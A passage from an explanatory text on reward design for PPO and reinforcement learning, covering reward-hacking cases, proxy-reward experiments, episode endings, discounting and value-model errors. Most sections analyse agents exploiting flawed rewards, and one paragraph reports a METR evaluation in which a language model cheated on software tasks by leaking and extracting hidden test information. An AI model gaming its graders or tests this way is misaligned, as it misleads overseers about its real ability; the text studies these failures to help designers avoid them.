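People play CoastRunners to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it circled and knocked over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

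Because the targets come back, the boat can keep earning points from the same three targets for as long as it stays in the lagoon. The pacing robot in the previous section had the same incentive. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, where anyone who saw only the score, 20% above human level, would have thought the agent had succeeded. The post doesn't report a fix, but it suggests research directions such as imitating human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games.

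Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. They point out that the boat would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon. A designer therefore can't judge a reward by its formula alone.

### Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game in which the player explores a large map, collects creatures and fights battles. Dharna and colleagues print his account of an early version, but the account doesn't name the algorithm. To encourage exploration, Whidden stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever a new screen didn't closely match any of them.

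This worked at first, and the agent soon left its starting room. Then it stopped in one part of the starting town. Whidden found that the area had animated water, flowers and walking characters, which produced a steady supply of new images. Watching them earned more reward than walking to the next town. He raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

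*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden also co-wrote, used PPO with a hand-written reward that summed four terms.

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each important battle or step in the story |
| Exploration | 0.005 for each map coordinate visited for the first time in the episode |
| Healing | 2.5 times the fraction of health regained, summed over the team |
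| Levels | 0.5 times the team's total level, with levels above 22 counting a quarter as much |

The healing term was meant to encourage useful habits, such as using potions and visiting Pokémon Centers, which restore a team's health. However, the formula rewards any health regained and does not penalize health lost. Agents that started the game with a creature called Bulbasaur exploited this by fighting wild Zubats in a cave called Mt. Moon. Zubats can drain health from an opponent, and Bulbasaur has a similar move, so both sides kept recovering and the battles went on almost indefinitely. Shortly before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent walked to a Pokémon Center and collected another healing reward.

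Restoring one creature from empty to full earns a reward of 2.5, which is more than the reward for an event and equal to the reward for 500 new map coordinates.

Pleines and colleagues could see the problem because they counted game milestones separately from the reward. They also trained agents without the healing term. The next milestone after Mt. Moon is Cerulean City.

| Starting creature | Healing term | Heals per episode | Reached Mt. Moon | Reached Cerulean City |
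|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbasaur | Yes | 399 | 94% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | No | 9 | 95% | 26% |
| Charmander | Yes | 26 | 67% | 53% |
| Charmander | No | 3 | 92% | 88% |
| Squirtle | Yes | 13 | 97% | 85% |
| Squirtle | No | 1 | 97% | 91% |

The same reward formula caused serious problems when the agent started with Charmander but few when it started with Squirtle, so a designer who had tested it only with Squirtle would have had little reason to suspect it. Chance also affected the outcome. Pleines and colleagues ran each set-up five times, and at least one Charmander run settled on fighting wild Pokémon near the starting town and going home to be healed by the player's mother.

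But without the term, the Squirtle agents almost never visited a Pokémon Center. A team that faints restarts at the last Center it visited, or at home if it has visited none, so these agents had to walk much further after each defeat. The share that beat Misty, the second gym leader, fell from 27% to 7%, although results varied a lot between runs. Pleines and colleagues conclude that the term needs a redesign.

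With the exploration term at its normal weight, 99% of the Squirtle agents beat Brock, the first gym leader. At ten times that weight, only 4% did. Without the term, the agents stayed close to their starting point and reached no milestones.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used PPO with GAE to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. On each later step, the hiders receive 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward.

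According to Dharna and colleagues, early versions of the arena had no edge. The hiders learned to use their head start to pick up a piece of wall and run backwards for the rest of the game, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They won every time because a hidden hider earned a reward of 1 per step no matter how far away it was. The researchers then put walls around the arena and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, which cancels the reward from ten steps of hiding.

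It's debatable whether the reward was at fault here, since it correctly measured whether the hiders were hidden. The researchers also wanted the game to stay in the arena, but neither the reward nor the simulated world enforced this. Dharna and colleagues class the case as a weakness of the environment, partly because the fix changed both the reward and the simulated world. Baker and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simplified games with one agent on each team and no walls, where the hiders ran away behind boxes. Those games produced only two stages of strategy, instead of the full version's six.

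A penalty may achieve little if the behaviour it discourages isn't essential to the strategy, as a variant of the game shows. The seekers earned 3 for each piece of food they collected, and the hiders lost 3. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues also penalised hiders for going near the arena's edge, to keep them close to the food, and tried three versions of this penalty.

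| When the edge penalty applied | Training samples before the hiders trapped the seekers |
|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion |
| After the preparation time | 70 billion |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion |

The hiders took longer to find the trick under stricter penalties, but they found it under all three. Under the strictest penalty, they stayed near the middle and pushed the seekers away with a long box. The trick broke no rule, so "unexpected solution" may be a better name for it than "reward hacking". To prevent it, a designer would have to change what made it rewarding, which is that trapped seekers can't eat.

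### A humanoid that moved on its hips

Simulated walking tasks usually end an episode when the robot's body drops below a set height, as in the two-legged walker of Schulman and colleagues. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Batra and colleagues, who removed this limit to see what a humanoid would do. They used Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence (PPGA) rather than plain PPO. PPGA searches for many different ways of moving and rewards new behaviour.

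Batra and colleagues distinguished gaits by the share of time that each foot touched the ground. They assumed that this value could not be 0 for both feet, since a walker has to put its feet down. But the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so both values were close to 0. This gait was worth keeping in the search because it was unlike the others. The researchers noticed it because they had thought its combination of values was unreachable.

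They removed the height limit as an experiment and had asked for variety, so they had nothing to repair. This makes it a weaker case of reward hacking than the boat or the Zubat battles, but it suggests that the height limit rules out a lot of behaviour that a reward for moving forwards would allow.

### A small code-repair controller

In a 2026 course project, two Stanford students used PPO to build a very small example of the problem. A fixed language model did the programming, and PPO trained a network with 6,729 parameters to choose each step from eight actions, including editing the program, writing a new test, running the tests and stopping. The basic reward was 1 for stopping with all tests passing.

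The students then added eight shaping terms to encourage careful checking. The controller earned 0.02 for the first test run after an edit, 0.05 for each failing test it fixed, 0.05 for writing a valid new test and another 0.10 if that test exposed a bug. It lost small amounts for habits such as repeating an action.

The controller ran the tests on 31% of its steps and stopped on 4% with the shaping terms, compared with 8% and 19% under a reward that had no shaping terms and penalized computation. The average episode grew from 5.2 steps to 14.5, out of a maximum of 20. Stopping now meant giving up further bonuses. Each new test that exposes a bug earns 0.15 in total, so seven earn slightly more than a finished repair, but only while the program is still broken. This arithmetic ignores the penalties, so it shows only that delaying the repair could earn more reward.

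The students noticed the problem because they measured success on 29 programs held out of training. Controllers trained on the basic reward repaired about 74% of these programs, while those trained with shaping repaired none in any of five runs. An earlier version of the reward gave a bonus for every test run after an edit. The students limited the bonus to the first test run, but the controllers still failed.

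The result of exactly zero probably exaggerates the change. In the final evaluation, the controller seems to have always taken its most probable action, so it would rarely or never have chosen an action with a probability of 4%. If it had instead sampled its actions, a 4% chance of stopping at each step would have made it stop in about 56% of 20-step episodes ($1 - 0.96^{20}$). This is student work on one small task, but the change went in the same direction in all five runs.

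### What longer training did

The code-repair runs also show that a reward can work early in training and fail later. After nine updates, four of the five controllers were solving 80–90% of the problems in a smaller test set. Three of those four had fallen to zero by the nineteenth update and the fourth by the twenty-ninth, and none had recovered when training ended at about the sixtieth. If the students had stopped after nine updates, they might have concluded that the shaping was harmless.

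In hide-and-seek, an exploit took far longer to appear. The hiders began to build shelters after about 25 million games. The seekers later learned to climb in over ramps, and after about 132 million games the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away first. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. Roughly 250 million games later, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The simulator lets agents move themselves even when they are off the ground, so an agent that holds on to the box beneath it can move the box too. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

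The flaw was in the simulator from the start, so the absence of box-riding in the first few hundred million games did not show that the simulator was sound. Competition may have made the discovery more likely, because each time one team found a good defence, the other had a new reason to look for a way around it. An agent training alone could have settled on a strategy and kept it.

### An experiment with nine faulty rewards

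People write up anecdotes because something went wrong, so anecdotes can't show how often an imperfect reward works well enough. Pan and colleagues, whose three kinds of misspecification appeared in the previous section, studied the question more systematically. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained policies on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

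In the traffic environment, the policy sets the acceleration of some cars while a standard model of human driving controls the others. In the pandemic environment, the policy decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the restrictions on a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third environment, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The last is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. Pan and colleagues trained the traffic and pandemic policies with PPO. They used other reinforcement learning algorithms for the rest, SAC for insulin and IMPALA for Riverraid.

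In the main experiment, they varied the size of the networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Algorithm | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | PPO | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | PPO | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
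| Traffic | PPO | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | PPO | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | PPO | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | PPO | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | IMPALA | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | IMPALA | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | SAC | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

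Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. For four of these, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward dropped suddenly above a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. All four transitions occurred with PPO, which failed on four of its six proxies. Each algorithm had its own tasks, so these results don't establish that PPO is more prone to sudden failure than SAC or IMPALA.

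The policy and the value model were always the same size. A larger value model may predict returns better and so give the policy more accurate advantage estimates. The experiment therefore can't show whether the larger policy or the larger value model caused the exploits.

#### The blocked merge

The clearest transition occurred in a task where cars join a highway from a ramp and the proxy reward is average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Pan and colleagues used one of these, with a single hidden layer of only four units, as an example of acceptable behaviour. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, which raised average speed but also average commute time, as in the 21-car example in the previous section.

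A designer who trained a series of increasingly large networks, but stopped while they still merged, would have seen only good behaviour and might have expected a larger network to merge more smoothly. Laidlaw and colleagues also saw the blocked ramp in their traffic runs two years later, so it is not just an accident of Pan's training runs.

#### How bad were the other failures?

The other failures are less clear-cut. In the pandemic environment, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure, though many people would call it good policy, because the true reward includes a political cost for imposing restrictions before the public can see signs of an outbreak, and the proxy leaves this cost out.

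In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin to do it. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, and priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. One visit is then as expensive as about 4,200 units of insulin, yet the larger networks' treatment was still more expensive overall. For a patient with good insurance, the same policy might be an improvement. In both cases the policy scored well on the proxy, and the harm came from a consequence that the designer left out of it.

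#### Why did four proxies do no harm?

Training on a flawed proxy reward can still raise the true reward if the same skill improves both. In one Riverraid experiment, the proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score, which players normally raise by shooting. Larger networks steered better, fired less and survived much longer. Their scores went up because surviving longer let them pass more checkpoints, which also earn points.

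Even so, some of these agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. A plane that doesn't move is safe and has nothing to shoot at, so these agents earned a high proxy reward. The table still lists this proxy as harmless because the overall trend was good.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies that failed had been poor stand-ins for the true reward from the start. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, once very early in training and once for the trained policy. The correlation was usually lower after training but still high, and it was negative only for the average-speed proxy at the merge. Several policies did worse on the true reward even though episodes with a high proxy reward also tended to have a high true reward. A designer who checked only for a positive correlation would therefore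 have approved most of the proxies that failed.

#### Training time, finer actions and better information

Network size is only one way to make a policy more capable, so Pan and colleagues varied three other things, each in one environment.

They varied the length of training only in Riverraid, so this result comes from IMPALA, not PPO. The proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy reward and the true reward rose together at first, but with further training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. This appears to be the same proxy that did no harm when only the network size changed, which suggests that a reward can pass one such test and fail another.

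Pan and colleagues tested the effect of finer actions on a PPO policy in a traffic environment. They rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In a pandemic environment, they gave a PPO policy better information by testing more of the population for infection. The true reward fell slightly, and the proxy reward showed no clear change.

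In these two PPO results, the policies seem to have moved between behaviours that earned about the same proxy reward but different true reward. Optimizing the proxy would not move a policy from the worse behaviour back to the better one. This differs from the usual picture of reward hacking, in which the policy trades true reward for more proxy reward.

In controlled PPO experiments, the evidence that more capable agents exploit rewards more is clearest for larger networks and less clear for finer actions and better information. The evidence on training time comes from hide-and-seek and the student project. This evidence does not show that more optimisation always leads to exploitation, since two of the six PPO proxies remained harmless even in the largest networks that Pan and colleagues tried.

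### Language models and programmed graders

Recent language models also exploit programmed scoring rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It defined cheating as trying to improve the result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same task-running software, though it adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before publication, which METR says didn't change its conclusions. The algorithm that trained GPT-5.6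 Sol is not public, so the finding is evidence about programmed rewards and graders, not about PPO. The cheating also made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

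## How do episode endings and discounting change the goal?

The return that PPO maximises depends on the reward formula, what ends an episode, the value the algorithm assigns to that ending, and the discount factor. Changing any of the last three can change which policy is best, even if the reward's terms and weights stay the same, though designers tend to treat them as details of the simulator or the algorithm.

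### When falling over is the best policy

Suppose a walking robot pays a cost of 1 at every step, for effort and for errors in following its commands. If it falls, it pays a penalty of 20 and the episode ends. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a robot that stays up indefinitely has a return of

$$-1 - \gamma - \gamma^2 - \dots = \frac{-1}{1-0.99} = -100$$

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step and has a return of −20 if it falls on its first step. If staying up would bring an even lower return, the best policy is to fall at once, because a fall ends the episode and avoids all later step penalties. PPO assigns a value of zero to everything after a fall, since no rewards follow the end of an episode. Ending the episode therefore removes any positive rewards the robot would have gone on to earn, but it benefits the robot when the remaining rewards would have been negative.

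The discount factor determines how large the fall penalty must be to discourage falling. A per-step penalty of $c$ adds up to $c/(1-\gamma)$ if the robot stays up indefinitely, and falling at once is the better policy whenever the fall penalty is smaller than that. Suppose the per-step penalty is 1 and the fall penalty is 20. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the total penalty for staying up is 10, so the robot does better to stay up. The two policies tie at 0.95, and at 0.999 the total for staying up is 1,000. A designer who raises $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 so that training takes later consequences into account would therefore make the same reward encourage falling.

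Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, found this incentive in a task small enough to plot in full. A controller with one adjustable number, $\theta$, had to balance a pendulum and was penalized for the squared angle from upright and the squared torque. The best setting was about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. A false optimum near 0 was better than the settings around it but worse than the best one. At that setting, the pendulum hangs down and the controller applies almost no torque.

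They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees). The pendulum could no longer hang down, but a new false optimum appeared at 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over the limit to stop the costs. A false optimum only matters if training gets stuck in it. The experiment didn't use PPO, but the incentive comes from the costs and the ending rule, so it applies to PPO too.

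Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest a penalty for ending early, a bonus for every step that doesn't end the episode, or rewards that are never negative. They favour the last option because it leaves no penalty or bonus to tune. A designer can turn a cost into a reward between 0 and 1 by using $e^{-\text{cost}}$, as in the velocity-tracking terms for ANYmal. But in their pendulum tests, CMA-ES, a gradient-free search method, made slower progress with the converted rewards than with the original costs.

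With non-negative rewards, ending episodes early can help a great deal. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used PPO to train simulated characters to copy recorded human movements. At each step, a character received a non-negative reward for how closely it matched the recording. The episode ended if the character's torso or head touched the ground, so falling meant losing all the reward it could still have collected. Without this rule, some characters fell over and mimed the movement while lying down.

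They scored the trained policies from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest possible return, and switched the rule off during testing so that it could not directly affect the scores.

| Movement | Trained with early endings | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Most of these figures come from one training run each, though Peng and colleagues say the behaviour was consistent across repeated runs. The incentive may not explain the whole gain. Early in training, a character that falls can rarely get up again, so without the rule most of the data would show it struggling on the ground.

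### How large should a survival bonus be?

In the falling-robot example, a survival bonus of 2 per step turns the penalty of 1 into a net reward of 1, so staying up is now worth +100 instead of −100. But the robot can collect this bonus without walking. Suppose standing still carries a penalty of 1 per step, as before, and walking earns an extra 0.5 per step for speed but has a 1% chance of causing a fall at each step. The returns are then as follows.

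| Survival bonus per step | Fall at once | Stand still | Walk | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −100 | −35 | Fall |
| 1 | −20 | 0 | 15 | Walk |
| 2 | −20 | 100 | 65 | Stand still |
| 5 | −20 | 400 | 214 | Stand still |

The bonus favours standing over walking because walking risks a fall, which ends the episode and loses all later bonuses. A larger bonus makes that loss larger. If neither behaviour could end the episode, the bonus would cancel out, since it is the same for both. On rough ground, where walking always carries some risk of falling, standing still may be the best policy under such a reward.

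On flat ground, a robot that walks well might never fall. With a bonus of 2, it would earn 150, more than a robot that stands still. But PPO improves a policy through small updates, and early policies walk badly. If walking badly earns less than standing still, training can settle on standing still before it produces a policy that walks well.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten random seeds for each. The rest of the reward increased with forward speed and decreased with effort, collisions and joints close to their limits. Without the bonus, training produced policies that fell forwards, which earned a little reward for forward speed during the fall. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never took a step. The default of 1 gave clearly the best results. The researchers left the bonus out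 of the test scores, so training with a larger bonus did not automatically raise a walker's score.

They trained with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience and learns Q-values, and they caution that other algorithms may respond differently. The best bonus for PPO could well differ from 1. It also depends on the size of the other reward terms, so a bonus of 1 won't necessarily suit another robot.

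Survival bonuses are still used to train the newest humanoids, and some are large. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train walking controllers for two Boston Dynamics Atlas robots and the smaller Unitree G1. In training on velocity commands, the survival reward had a weight of 30, while the rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate had weights of 5 each. A robot that followed its commands perfectly would therefore get three quarters of its positive reward for surviving. The conditions that ended an episode included a torso height below half a metre, a collision between the feet and a very hard impact.

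Zhang and colleagues use the survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. The total could otherwise turn negative because the training also rewards the robot for copying human movement and subtracts the squared error. By their formula, each copying term drops below zero once its error exceeds about twice the normal variation in the movement.

The policy had already learned to walk from human motion data before this stage began, so training probably never involved a trade-off between standing still and walking clumsily. Otherwise, a survival weight of 30 might have encouraged standing still. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy from scratch and adjusted its survival reward to suit the rest of the reward formula.

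### Time limits are not always endings

A fall is a true ending: the robot can earn nothing more, so zero is the correct value for its future. A time limit often exists only so that the simulator can restart the robot somewhere else and collect more varied data. A robot that is walking well when time runs out would have gone on earning rewards. PPO should then bootstrap, just as it does when a batch stops in the middle of an episode. With one-step targets, the rule for the value model is

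$$V^{\text{targ}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot walks steadily and earns a reward of 1 per step, so the value model should predict 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At the time limit, the correct target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, but software that treats the limit as an ending uses a target of 1. The robot's sensors show the same thing halfway through the episode as at the end, so the value model gets targets of about 100 and of 1 for the same observation and can only learn a value in between.

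The mistake also affects the policy. If the value model predicts 100 just before the time limit, the one-step error there is $1 + 0 - 100 = -99$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, GAE multiplies this error by about 0.94 for each step further back, so it lowers the advantage of an action taken ten steps before the limit by about 54. PPO then makes good actions less likely because the episode reached its time limit.

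Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that if the task itself ends at the time limit, the policy and the value model should receive the remaining time as an input. If the limit is only a convenience of training, the algorithm should bootstrap when it reaches the limit. They used a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move gave a reward of −1, and staying put gave 0. They stopped every episode after three steps and changed only how the algorithm treated the limit.

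| Treatment of the limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| An ending, remaining time hidden | Head for the nearest goal, even with too little time to reach it |
| An ending, remaining time visible | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| An interruption, with bootstrapping | Head for the goal worth 50 |

The grid experiment used Q-learning, but for larger tasks Pardo and colleagues used PPO with ten random seeds. They first compared ordinary PPO with a version that also took the remaining time as an input, on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, ordinary PPO often improved as quickly at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to better policies reaching the time limit more often, which gives the value model more of the conflicting targets. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the conflicts are larger,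 and ordinary PPO often diverged.

One of these tasks was Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forwards and staying up. With a limit of 300 steps and the time as an input, it learned to throw itself forwards just before the end. This covers the most distance in 300 steps, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued. Ordinary PPO at $\gamma = 1$ sometimes learned to stand in place and collect the reward for staying up.

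Bootstrapping at the time limit made a large difference for robots that should keep going. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. PPO with bootstrapping clearly outperformed ordinary PPO. With bootstrapping, Hopper could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, even after training on 200-step episodes.

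In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a target, which then moved somewhere else. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while tests lasted 1,000. PPO reached far more targets with bootstrapping than without it. Without bootstrapping, nothing in the training data gave value to being well placed for the next target.

Reda and colleagues later found the same benefit with TD3. It was greatest for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit, a four-legged "ant" and the half cheetah. But if the value model's predictions are poor, bootstrapping feeds their errors back into the targets.

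### A robot dog that waited and then sprinted

A study from ETH Zurich ran into most of these problems at once. In 2021, the group had trained ANYmal to match a commanded velocity at every moment. A year later, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, gave it a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. They again used PPO. The task reward was zero for the first five seconds, and in the last second it was

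$$r_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{T_r} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres and $T_r$ is the length of the reward period, here one second. The robot was free to choose its route and speed, and it could slow down before a jump without losing any task reward. Throughout the episode it paid penalties for torque, collisions, abrupt actions and violent movements of the joints and feet. A temporary reward for moving towards the target helped it get started. The software removed this once the task reward reached half its maximum.

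When the reward period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, much like Hopper at the finishing line. A real robot would then crash, because it isn't reset when the episode ends.

To test the effect of timing, the researchers also trained a version that received the same distance reward at every step. The table shows the hardest terrain each version crossed with a 95% success rate in simulation.

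| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Distance reward at every step | Distance reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (step height) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

A distance reward at every step encourages speed, because the robot earns more by arriving early. The policy trained this way moved so aggressively that the researchers didn't try it on the real robot, for fear of damage. They had not tuned this version separately, so better penalties might have made it less aggressive. The policy trained with the reward at the end ran on the real ANYmal, where it jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed onto a box 0.55 metres high.

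#### Why did it wait?

Because of discounting, the policy first learned to stand still until the last moment and then run. The task reward arrives in the final second no matter when the robot sets off, so waiting doesn't reduce it. The penalties are larger when the robot walks, but they count for less if they come later. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 10 counts as only about 3.7 if it comes 100 steps later. A sprint at that point could incur a penalty of up to 27 and still have a smaller discounted penalty than a walk that incurs 10 now.

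Rudin and colleagues point out that a real robot's energy use should not be discounted, since a joule drains the battery equally whenever the robot uses it. They still kept $\gamma$ below 1 because they considered this necessary for stability. To discourage waiting, they added a stalling penalty of −1 to the reward whenever the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. This does not remove the preference for later penalties over earlier ones. By the formula, a robot moving at 0.11 metres per second also avoids the stalling penalty.

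#### Why was training unstable?

The new reward also made training less reliable. From early in the episode, the value model had to predict a reward that came only at the end, and only if the robot had not crashed. Rudin and colleagues report that this seemed harder than predicting the steady rewards of velocity tracking, and that changing only the random seed could make a run fail.

They doubled the recording length from 24 to 48 steps per robot, which with 4,096 robots gives nearly 200,000 samples per batch, and shortened episodes from 20 seconds to six. They also stopped bootstrapping at the time limit, which they say made training more stable, but they still list instability among the method's weaknesses.

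The last change is correct because the deadline in the new task is part of the goal. Nothing that happens afterwards counts, so the value at the deadline is zero, and bootstrapping would add an estimate of rewards that do not exist. Velocity tracking has no natural end, so its time limit is only an interruption, and failing to bootstrap there would be the mistake that Pardo's group warned about. In the new task, the policy and the value model also receive the remaining time as an input. Both can therefore distinguish a robot with four seconds left from one with none, and the value model can learn a separate prediction for each.

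## How do errors in the value model mislead the policy?

Errors in the value model affect the policy only through the advantages, and much of their effect averages out. The rest acts like an unintended extra reward for reaching states whose value the model overestimates. The size of this extra reward depends largely on $\lambda$.

### What an error does to the advantage

Write the model's prediction as $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + b(s)$, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the current policy really gets on average and $b(s)$ is the error. A positive $b$ means that the model overrates the state. The one-step error then changes by $\gamma b(s_{t+1}) - b(s_t)$. When GAE adds up these one-step errors, each later state comes in twice, with a plus sign as the new forecast of one step and a minus sign as the old forecast of the next. Collecting the terms gives the change in the advantage:

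$$\Delta\hat{A}_t = -b(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\left[b(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\lambda\, b(s_{t+2}) + (\gamma\lambda)^2 b(s_{t+3}) + \dots\right]$$

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for episodes of limited length. It also shows that the error at the action's own state, $-b(s_t)$, does not affect the expected policy gradient.

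Like the prediction itself, $-b(s_t)$ doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels on average. Suppose the policy network outputs a score for each action, and one action has probability 0.25. The gradient moves that action's score by 0.75 times the advantage when the policy takes it, and by −0.25 times the advantage when the policy takes any other action. Adding −10 to every advantage in the state changes the average movement by $0.25 \times 0.75 \times (-10) + 0.75 \times (-0.25) \times (-10) = 0$.

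The cancellation holds on average over many visits, but a robot may pass through a given state only once per batch. If $b$ is 10 and the real advantages are around 1, that single visit lowers the probability of whatever the robot did, good or bad, and only visits to similar states offset it. So an error at the action's own state adds noise. Clipping also prevents exact cancellation, because it treats positive and negative advantages differently. Reusing a batch after the policy has changed prevents it too. Su and colleagues leave both effects out of this result and bound them separately.

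Errors at later states are more harmful because different actions lead to different states. The robot arm from the first section reaches, grips and lifts, with value predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and $\gamma = 1$. Raising the second prediction by 0.3, to 0.9, has these effects:

| | Reach | Grip | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$, original | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $\lambda = 0$, with the error | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
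| $\lambda = 0.95$, original | 0.4705 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$, with the error | 0.4855 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| $\lambda = 1$, original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $\lambda = 1$, with the error | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The grip loses 0.3 at every value of $\lambda$, but so would any other action taken from the same position. The reach gains 0.3 at $\lambda = 0$, only 0.015 at $\lambda = 0.95$, and nothing at $\lambda = 1$. An action that led somewhere else would not have received this gain.

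This can make PPO favour the worse of two actions. Suppose the arm can also approach from above, which succeeds 70% of the time, as the value model correctly predicts. The ordinary reach succeeds 60% of the time, but the model predicts 90%. The model correctly values the starting position at 0.5, which is lower than either success rate because the policy still tries worse actions there. The true advantages are therefore 0.2 for the approach from above and 0.1 for the reach. At $\lambda = 0$, the reach's estimated advantage, averaged over many attempts, is 0.4, so PPO favours the reach. At $\lambda = 0.95$, that average falls to 0.115, and the approach from above correctly ranks first.

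### Small errors in many states

The drop from 0.3 to 0.015 at $\lambda = 0.95$ assumes that the value model misjudges only one state. Neural networks give similar outputs for similar inputs, so they tend to misjudge whole regions, and then more of the error reaches the advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, if the model overrates the next ten states by the same amount, about 38% of that amount ends up in the advantage. If it overrates all later states equally, the share is 83%.

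Even an error that is the same in every state can change behaviour, because PPO sets the value after a fall to exactly zero. Suppose the value model overrates every state by 10. The estimated return for an action followed by a long walk rises by about 8.3 because the later states are overrated, while the estimate for an action followed by an immediate fall doesn't change. Overrating every state therefore acts like a survival bonus, and underrating every state acts like a penalty for staying up. The previous section showed how much such a bonus or penalty can change what a robot learns.

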